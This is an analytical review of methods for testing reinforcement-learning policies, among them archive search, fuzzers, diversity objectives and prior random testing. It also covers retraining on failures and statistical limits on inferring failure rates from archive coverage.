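Archive search found the most clusters of failures on Bipedal Walker, but its lead over random testing was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. On CARLA, it found fewer clusters on average than random testing. These results therefore give no evidence that archive search finds more kinds of failure than random testing in the same time. MDPFuzz found more failures than archive search, but they fell into fewer clusters on both tasks.

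Kang and colleagues report SeqDivFuzz's results on Bipedal Walker inconsistently. In one passage they credit the method with the most varied failing behaviour, with a score of 8, but in the results table 8.0 is the score for starting situations and the score for behaviour is 2.0. Other passages match the table. The abstract's claim that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding varied behaviour therefore rests on CARLA, where the method came second and its results varied widely.

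The measure is also questionable. Random tests spread over the whole range of starting situations, yet on all three tasks the starts that failed formed only 2.0 clusters. If Kang and colleagues clustered each method's failures separately, as the many scores of exactly 2.0 suggest, the number of clusters measures how clearly the failures separate into groups. A broad, even spread gets a low score because it has no clear groups, while a few tight clumps can get a high one. Counting how many cells of a shared grid each method fills would avoid this problem, but the result would depend on the grid's axes.

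Kang and colleagues also found that the failing starts that different methods found hardly overlapped, and concluded that each method explores a different region. But there are so many possible tests that two runs of the same method would hardly overlap either. If 1.81% of the 1.07 billion Bipedal Walker courses fail, there are about 19 million failing courses. Two random searches that each found 8,026 of them would share only about three. Their advice to combine methods may still be good, but the lack of overlap doesn't support it.

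Another experiment gives a better idea of how similar the failures found by different methods are. A classifier learned to recognise an approaching fall in Bipedal Walker from the last 25 steps of failing runs and random 25-step stretches of successful ones. When trained on failures from archive search, it was right 99.7% of the time on data from MDPFuzz and 97.3% of the time on data from random testing, so the falls found by all three methods probably look much alike just before they happen.

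The classifier was right on 93.5% of the samples from CureFuzz, but it missed about 22% of the falls. Only 30% of the samples were failures, and it raised no false alarms, so all its errors were missed falls. CureFuzz seems to have found some kinds of fall that are rare or absent among the archive's failures, even though its own failures formed only two clusters.

### Retraining on the failures

A developer can also use failures to improve the policy. Kang and colleagues tried this on Bipedal Walker. For each testing method, they mixed 10,000 steps from failing runs with 90,000 from the policy's original training, then trained the policy further on the mixture. They sampled each failing step ten times as often as a normal one, so failing steps made up about 53% of the samples. Then they ran the testing methods again for 12 hours from the same starts.

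Retraining the policy on the archive's failures reduced the number of failures that archive search found by 41.5%, from 2,418 to 1,414. This was the largest improvement when each retrained policy was tested with the same method that had found its training failures, and Kang and colleagues attribute it to the variety and quality of the archive's tests. But they also tested each retrained policy with the other methods. The table shows the change in the number of failures, so negative values are improvements. The last column gives the number of failures on a fixed set of 1,000 random tests, of which the original policy failed 16.

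| Failures used for retraining | Change under archive search | Under random testing | Under MDPFuzz | Failures on 1,000 fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive search | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | 19 |
| Random testing | −51.2% | −8.1% | −24.5% | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | −59.3% | −10.7% | −19.5% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | −57.7% | +47.8% | +26.1% | 17 |
| G-Model | +2.9% | +27.6% | +15.3% | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −79.5% | −17.5% | −6.7% | 16 |

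After retraining on the archive's failures, the policy did better under archive search but worse under both random testing and MDPFuzz. This is a form of overfitting, in which the policy improves on the tests one method tends to produce but not on the task in general. For example, suppose archive search mostly finds courses with several stumps in a row, and the robot learns to lift its legs higher. If the same search starts again from the same courses, it will find fewer falls. But the new gait may be less stable on steps, which appear in many of the random tests.

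The fixed tests show this kind of exchange. Of the 19 tests that the retrained policy failed, 15 were tests it had passed before. Retraining therefore fixed 12 of the 16 original failures and introduced 15 new ones. (The increase from 16 to 19 is too small to mean much by itself.)

The 41.5% improvement is a drop in the number of failures that archive search finds, and failures from four of the other five methods reduced that number by more. CureFuzz was one of the four, but its failures also made the policy much worse under random testing, so a drop in this number is weak evidence of a better policy. The number also seems unstable for some other reason. Archive search found 7,330 failures in the original policy in the main comparison but only 2,418 at the start of this experiment, and Kang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

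CureFuzz is even less useful for evaluating retrained policies. It found 804 failures before retraining and between 785 and 804 for each of the six retrained policies, perhaps because it again stopped after one failure per start.

Only the failures from random testing, MDPFuzz and SeqDivFuzz led to improvements in all three "change" columns. SeqDivFuzz found just 85 failures, but this hardly mattered because every method contributed the same 10,000 steps. The results are still noisy. The policy retrained on random failures did slightly better in the 12-hour random test but worse on the fixed tests, with 26 failures instead of 16. Kang and colleagues don't report the spread of results for this experiment, so it's unclear which of the smaller differences are real.

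The CureFuzz paper makes a similar claim for its own method. It reports that CureFuzz found 73% fewer failures in a neural network that steers aircraft away from collisions after the network was repaired using failures CureFuzz had found earlier. Here too, the same method was used to find the failures and to evaluate the repair. A developer who wants to know whether retraining has worked should keep the tests from at least one other method out of the training data.

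### Diversity as a second objective

A search can also favour different failures without an archive. Bartlett and colleagues did this by extending Indago, a tool that Biagiola and Tonella (2024) built to save simulation time and described in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning agents with surrogate models*. Indago trains a classifier on situations in which the agent failed or succeeded during its own training. It then searches for situations that the classifier predicts will cause a failure, and runs the agent only on the most promising ones. Biagiola and Tonella found 50% more failures with Indago than with earlier techniques.

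Indago's search maximises only the predicted probability of failure. The extended version, INDAGO-Nexus, also maximises how much a new test differs from those it has already selected. For example, test A might have a predicted failure probability of 0.95 but closely resemble an earlier test, while B has a probability of 0.8 and is quite different, and C has a probability of 0.2 and is more different still. No test beats another on both objectives, so the search keeps all three and needs another rule to choose between them. Bartlett and colleagues tried choosing the test with the highest failure probability, which would be A, and the test with the best compromise between the two objectives, which would probably be B.

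They compared one version, which uses the compromise rule, with Indago on three agents, running each tool 50 times. They counted distinct failures by clustering the failing runs, as Kang and colleagues later did. The table gives medians.

| Agent | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Distinct failures, Indago | Reduction in time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 7 | 5 | 18% |
| Driving round a track | 5.5 | 3 | 67% |
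| Humanoid robot walking | 1 | 1 | 36% |

In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures in total, with a median of 10 against 14.5 for the other tool, but more of them were distinct. A tester who counted only total failures would have chosen the tool that found less variety. The driving result is less reliable, because the number of distinct failures varied by six across the middle half of the runs. In the humanoid task, both tools found so few failures that there was little variety to measure.

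The rule for choosing between candidates mattered as much as the second objective. When INDAGO-Nexus chose the candidate with the highest probability in the parking task, it found only three or four distinct failures, fewer than Indago. Bartlett and colleagues say the compromise rule was consistently better, but in the driving task it found 5 to 5.5 distinct failures, fewer than the six found with the highest-probability rule.

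INDAGO-Nexus measures differences between starting situations, so it can compare tests without running them and doesn't need cell borders. The advantage of a grid of behaviours is that it can keep a test with an unusual outcome even if its starting situation looks ordinary. Bartlett and colleagues didn't compare their tool with a grid archive, so it isn't known which approach finds more kinds of failure in the same number of runs.

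### Finding the first failure

If a policy almost never fails, a tester may first want to know how long a method takes to find any failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compares methods on this measure and proposes a new one, Prior Random Testing (PRT). The tester specifies in advance which starting conditions look hardest, such as the strongest pushes in Lunar Lander, and PRT tries those first while spreading its tests evenly. It uses neither rewards nor the results of earlier tests.

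PRT builds each test one number at a time, placing each number in or near the largest gap left by earlier tests. This favours the ends of the range. If the range is 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8, the midpoint between them is 0.25 from the nearest test, but 0 is 0.3 away, so the next value will be close to 0. If the hardest starting states are in the middle, as Lin and colleagues expected for Mountain Car, a simple formula can move values from the ends of the range to the middle.

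The tested policies failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions. The last row is the expected average for random testing, which is 100,000 divided by the number of failures.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Archive search (MAP-Elites) | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
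| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Random testing, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |

PRT needed far fewer tests than random testing on the first three tasks. On the humanoid task it needed 58% fewer, but random testing seems to have been unlucky there. Compared with the 893 tests that random testing would be expected to need, PRT needed about 41% fewer. PRT's lead over archive search and CureFuzz on that task was not statistically significant.

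Archive search needed more tests than random testing to find a failure on three of the four tasks. The Lunar Lander result is weak evidence about the archive, because Lin and colleagues used the settings of Mazouni and colleagues, whose search begins with 1,000 random tests. At 164 failures per 100,000 tests, those 1,000 tests have an 81% chance of including a failure, so in most runs the search would have found its first failure before it altered any tests.

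The archive's score is useful when the failing starts are surrounded by starts with low rewards. This is the case in Mountain Car, where archive search needed less than a third as many tests as random testing. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns a reward of 500, so easy and narrow successes get the same score. Lunar Lander is in between, because some safe landings from ordinary starts also earn low rewards and can mislead the search.

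MDPFuzz was the only method to beat PRT, and it did so only on Mountain Car. Its count of 96 tests is misleading because it leaves out 2,000 random starts that the policy had passed, which Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz first. The running times confirm this omission, since MDPFuzz took 4.7 seconds in total and 2,000 random tests take about nine. A tester who ran 2,000 random tests on this policy would have a 67% chance of finding a failure before MDPFuzz began.

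PRT depends on the tester's guess about which starts are hard. For Mountain Car the guess was slightly wrong, because the failures were near position −0.3 instead of −0.5, and PRT needed more tests there than in Cart Pole or Lunar Lander. But such guesses may be easier to make than they sound. Lin and colleagues trained policies for three of the tasks with eight algorithms in total, and on each task the main clusters of failures were in the expected regions for every algorithm used. This is also encouraging for Betten and colleagues' reusable suites, which they had tried only on policies trained with a single algorithm.

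Lin and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each method spread 10,000 tests over the possible starts. Higher entropy means a wider spread. In Cart Pole, it was 0.45 for PRT, 0.21 for random testing and −4.35 for archive search, so the archive's tests effectively occupied about a hundredth of the volume that the random tests did. The low value isn't necessarily a flaw, because an archive spreads tests over behaviours rather than starts. But archive search also missed a group of failing starts near the left end of the track, and Lin and colleagues report that it had difficulty finding them even with more tests.

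## What a filled archive leaves unknown

The finished Cart Pole archive was missing a group of failing starts, and a tester who had only the archive would not have known. Lin and colleagues noticed the gap because they had also tested the same policy in other ways. A well-filled grid can be misleading in other respects, some of which remain however long the search runs.

### Different episodes in the same cell

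The Bipedal Walker grid uses average position and average body angle, and these averages can hide a whole way of walking as well as a brief fall. Suppose the robot leans forward by 0.1 radians throughout walk A, while in walk B its body swings evenly between −0.3 and 0.5 radians, which also averages 0.1. If the robot moves at the same pace in both walks, they share a cell, and the archive keeps the one that earned less reward. That could be walk A, for instance because its motors worked harder. The tester then sees a steady walk that passed, and learns nothing about walk B or about a slightly wilder swing that ends in a fall. Smaller cells wouldn't separate the two walks, because their averages are identical.

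The archive keeps the test with the lowest reward found in each cell. A policy that passes this test has presumably passed the others tried in that cell, provided that low reward reliably indicates danger. In the earlier example with five landings it did not, because a safe landing with a low reward displaced a crash. A pass also covers only the tests that the search tried. It is therefore stronger evidence in a cell reached by 200 tests than in a cell reached by one, but the finished grid looks the same in both cases.

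A log of all the tests solves part of the problem. For each cell, the tester can record how many tests landed there, how many failed, and the range of some feature that isn't on the grid, such as the largest tilt. The largest tilt is 0.1 radians in walk A and 0.5 in walk B, so the tester would notice that the cell mixes two ways of walking and could use the largest tilt as an axis in the next search. The log takes some storage but no extra episodes.

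The log is less useful for isolated failures, because a policy can pass every recorded test around a starting state and still fail from that state. Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of several policies with up to 100,000 tests each and found isolated failures scattered outside the large clusters.

### How many cells could be filled

Archive coverage is hard to interpret because the number of reachable cells is usually unknown. Suppose a Lunar Lander archive fills 400 of 2,500 cells, or 16%. If the policy corrects most pushes so well that only 500 cells are reachable from any permitted start, the tests have covered 80% of the reachable cells, but if 2,000 are reachable, they have covered 20%. Retraining can also lower coverage by improving the policy, since a lander that no longer hits the ground hard can't fill the cells for hard landings.

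For small tasks, the tester can count the cells a policy can reach, and so find the true denominator for coverage, by running every possible case. Running a policy from all 300 starts of the standard Taxi map would show exactly which cells it can reach. The 4 million Lunar Lander runs by Mazouni and Gotlieb would come close to showing this for one policy and one landscape, if each run also recorded where and how fast the craft touched down.

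For larger tasks, testers can borrow a method from ecology. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for new species. A biologist who keeps catching unknown species has probably not found them all. If n random tests have reached f₁ cells exactly once, the chance that the next random test reaches a new cell is roughly f₁/n. With 5,000 tests and 40 such cells, that estimate is 0.8%.

Ecologists also have a cautious estimate of the number of missing species, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. With 20 cells reached twice, this gives 1,600/40 = 40 missing cells. At least about 440 cells would then be reachable, so the 400 filled cells would be at most about 91% of them. The true number could be far higher, because the remaining 0.8% chance might be spread over thousands of extremely rare cells.

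In experiments on ordinary software, *STADS* found that the chance of a new discovery was a useful indicator of the risk that a fuzzer had missed a vulnerability it could have found. But the calculation assumes that the chance of reaching each species stays about the same during testing. An archive search changes these chances whenever it fills a new cell and starts altering the test stored there. The resulting error is large early on and shrinks as discoveries slow.

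*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting a correction that ecologists use when they search more intensively around each find. The correction gives more weight to observations that were less likely to be sampled. No ready-made version exists for search-based testing, and the calculation would be difficult for an archive because a test's chance of being run depends on all its ancestors. A simpler option is to calculate the estimate only from random tests, such as the 1,000 that Mazouni and colleagues use to start MAP-Elites.

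### Features that don't fit on the grid

A 50 × 50 grid covers only two features. If a tester used all six measurements that Mazouni and colleagues considered for Bipedal Walker, the grid would grow from 2,500 cells to 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion. At the speed of Kang and colleagues' random tests, filling it would take about 48 years even if every test landed in a new cell. The humanoid robot's starting state has 47 numbers, and allowing just two values for each gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, combinations.

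A tester can use several small grids, one for each pair of measurements. Six measurements form 15 pairs, and 15 grids of 2,500 cells have only 37,500 cells in total. One episode can supply an entry for every grid, so this needs no extra simulation unless the tester runs a separate search on each grid. Kang and colleagues similarly recommend measuring diversity in more than one way.

Pairs can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. In this invented example, the walker falls only when it moves fast, leans far forward and often has both legs off the ground:

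| Test | Speed | Lean | Both legs off the ground | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | small | rarely | pass |
| 2 | low | large | often | pass |
| 3 | high | small | often | pass |
| 4 | high | large | rarely | pass |

Every pairwise combination of speed, lean and jump frequency occurs, so all three 2 × 2 grids are full, and no cell contains a failure. But the dangerous combination of high speed, large lean and frequent jumps never occurs. A grid with all three axes would expose the gap, since four of its eight cells would be empty. With 50 intervals per axis, however, the 20 possible sets of three measurements would need 2.5 million cells. The tester has to decide which measurements to combine, and the archive can't reveal gaps in features that nobody thought to measure.

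### Failing cells and the chance of failure

If 10% of the filled cells contain a failure, it is tempting to conclude that the policy fails 10% of the time. The actual probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(c) · P(failure | c), summed over all cells c

where P(c) is the chance that an episode in normal use falls into cell c, and P(failure | c) is the chance that such an episode fails. An archive measures neither. Two invented policies, each with 1,000 filled cells, show how misleading the share of failing cells can be:

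| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a failure | 100 (10%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Share of episodes in use that fall into those cells | 0.01% | 40% |
| Share of those episodes that fail | 50% | 5% |
| Probability of failure in use | 0.005% | 2% |

Policy P has 100 failing cells and policy Q has only one, yet P fails once in 20,000 episodes while Q fails once in 50. This could happen if P's failures all need extreme pushes and Q's failing cell covers the spot where the craft usually lands.

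The share of failing tests also doesn't measure how often the agent would fail in use, because it depends on how the tester chose the tests. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, the share was three times as high with archive search as with random testing for the same walker. Even the rate for random tests applies only to courses like those the test generator draws. A robot that mostly walks on flat ground would have a different failure rate.

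To bound the probability of failure, the tester needs independent random tests from the conditions of use. If the policy fails with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 5,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/5,000 = 0.06%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, if n is above 30.

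An archive search with 5,000 passes doesn't give the same bound. If its first 1,000 tests were random draws from the conditions of use, they alone give a bound of 0.3%. The other 4,000 are altered copies of earlier tests and may all fall in a small part of the conditions the policy will meet. It is reasonable to argue informally that passing tests chosen to be hard should count for more than passing random ones, but turning that argument into a number would require knowing how the search's choices relate to normal use.

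The 95% bound also isn't a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in later calculations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with what the tester believed beforehand. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, 5,000 passes give an expected rate of 1/5,002, or about 0.02%. That predicts about 200 failures in a million episodes, compared with 600 if the upper bound is used as a forecast. Another common starting assumption halves the estimate to about 0.01%. Because such neutral assumptions can disagree, Winkler and colleagues advise using all the available information, which for a trained policy might include the failure rates of earlier versions.

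Random tests and an archive complement each other. Policy P has a 78% chance of passing 5,000 random tests, so a tester who ran only those would probably see no failures. The archive finds 100 failing cells for the developers to work on, and the random tests show that such failures are rare in use. The main drawback of random testing is the number of episodes it needs. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 passes, or about 15 hours in CARLA at the speed of the random tests by Kang and colleagues. Bounding it at one in a million takes 3 million passes, or about 21 months. The developers also have to start again with new random tests after retraining, because the old results apply only to the old policy.

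### Counting faults

Counting failing cells doesn't give the number of faults either. A lander whose only fault is firing its main engine too late might fill 30 cells by hitting the ground hard at 30 different positions. Conversely, another lander might touch down at the same place and speed in two tests and tip over in both, once because the policy ignored a tilt and once because it fired a side thruster for too long. The archive keeps only one of these tests, so developers who fix the fault behind it may think the cell is safe.

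Clusters of similar failures are only a rough guide to their causes, because two failures can look alike without having the same cause. On Bipedal Walker, the clusters that Kang and colleagues got from archive search held roughly 450 failures each, and the falls within a cluster may not all share a cause.

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) look for the decision that went wrong. They call a state *safe* if some policy could avoid disaster from there whatever chance events occur. A fault is a decision by the tested policy that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

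Suppose a car hits a wall at step 60. Braking at step 54 could still have prevented the crash, but the policy accelerated, and from step 55 on no action could prevent it. A test started from any of steps 0 to 54 would end in the same avoidable crash, so a tester could count 55 failing starts even though there is only one fault, the decision to accelerate at step 54.

To find the bad decision behind a failure, Jain and colleagues work backwards through the failed run, searching at each state for an alternative policy that stays safe. They tested this on neural-network policies for tasks such as sliding puzzles, driving a truck along a line and balancing a pole. Their best search method found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. A run can contain several because the agent may avoid failure by chance after one bad decision and then make another. The remaining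 14% may include runs in which no policy could have avoided failure from the start, and runs in which the search reached its limit of 30 minutes or 12 GB of memory.

This method could sort an archive's failures by cause. If crashes in 30 cells all result from accelerating in similar states, they probably share a defect. If two crashes in one cell result from different decisions, they should count separately. Testers would still have to judge which faults share a defect, because a fault here means one action in one state. A lander that fires too late at heights of 50, 51 and 52 metres has three such faults but probably a single defect in its network.

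The method also needs a model that lists what can happen after each action. Most checks of a single state took a fraction of a second, but proving that no safe alternative existed was sometimes much slower. A tester with only a simulator could try a simpler approximation by replaying a failing run and letting a second policy take over at different steps. The failure was still avoidable at the last step from which the second policy passes. It may have been avoidable later too, since a better policy might have avoided it.

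### Checking the decisions that matter most

With a fuller model, a tester can prove a policy is safe in states where nobody has run it. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use a model that lists all states and actions and the probability of each next state. For every state s, they compute bounds on the chance of staying safe. The upper bound U(s) assumes the policy takes the safest action wherever they haven't checked its decision, and the lower bound L(s) assumes the most dangerous one. Checking more decisions brings the bounds closer together.

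They begin with the states where the choice of action makes the most difference. If U(s, a) is the best remaining chance of staying safe after action a, the importance of a state is

importance(s) = max U(s, a) − min U(s, a), over all actions a

Suppose an agent stands next to a pool of lava. Turning away keeps the best possible chance at 1, while stepping forward lowers it to 0.7, so the importance is 0.3. In the middle of an empty room, every action leaves the chance at 1, so the importance is 0. If the policy turns away at every dangerous spot, its choices in the empty room can't lead it into the lava, so testers don't need to check them.

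Pranger and colleagues tried this on a small grid world with lava and slippery floor tiles. After checking 33 decisions, they had classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they checked decisions in random order, they had to check nearly all 196. In a drone task with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the time from about 30 minutes to four and a half. In the strongest wind they tried, they found 775 states from which the drone's policy was unsafe although a safe alternative existed.

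These bounds also give a range for the failure rate. If μ(s) is the chance that an episode in use starts in state s, the probability of failure lies between Σ μ(s) · (1 − U(s)) and Σ μ(s) · (1 − L(s)). Unlike the 3/n rule, this range has no sampling error, but it depends on the model being accurate. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot. The method also requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

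The number of states is the main obstacle. The largest task Pranger and colleagues tried was a skiing game with 2.2 million states. Dividing each of the lander's eight state values into 50 intervals would give a grid with roughly 18 million times as many. On the skiing game, they also tested a faster version that groups similar states into clusters and runs the policy from only 20% of the states in each. If all these runs pass, the whole cluster counts as safe. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this version needed up to five times fewer tests and reduced the running time from 127 to 86 minutes.

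Clustering brings back the problem of different episodes sharing one cell. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe and the tester picks five at random, the chance of missing it is 80%. If five are unsafe, the chance of missing all of them is still 29%, so the faster version no longer proves that the policy is safe.

### Starting at the edge of danger

Without a complete model, testers can still start the agent near the points where a search for a route to the goal had to backtrack. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* calls these points *boundary states*. The agent can still avoid disaster from a boundary state, but some action there can lead to a *bad state*, from which every policy ends in disaster.

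If the simulator is random, the search has to repeat each action to find its different outcomes. To have a 90% chance of finding an outcome that occurs 10% of the time, it must repeat every action 22 times in every state it visits.

The testers start the agent at each boundary state and also a few steps before and after it. They can also try every sequence of k actions leading up to the boundary state, which takes 25 tests per state for five actions and k = 2. In experiments with Super Mario Bros., an agent with a large set of actions failed about 38% of the basic boundary tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary exposed failures that the basic tests missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster.

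The search was this fast partly because a simple set of moves is enough to finish most levels. Mazouni and colleagues point out that it can take a lot of computation on harder tasks and may not find any boundary states. It also examines only the surroundings of one successful route, so an agent that takes a different route may meet dangers the tests never included. A behaviour archive, by contrast, contains only situations the policy reaches from the permitted starts. An agent that fails at a boundary state may never get there by itself, so the 38% is not a failure rate in normal play. The tester can check how often ordinary random runs pass close to each boundary state and first fix the failures near those visited most often.
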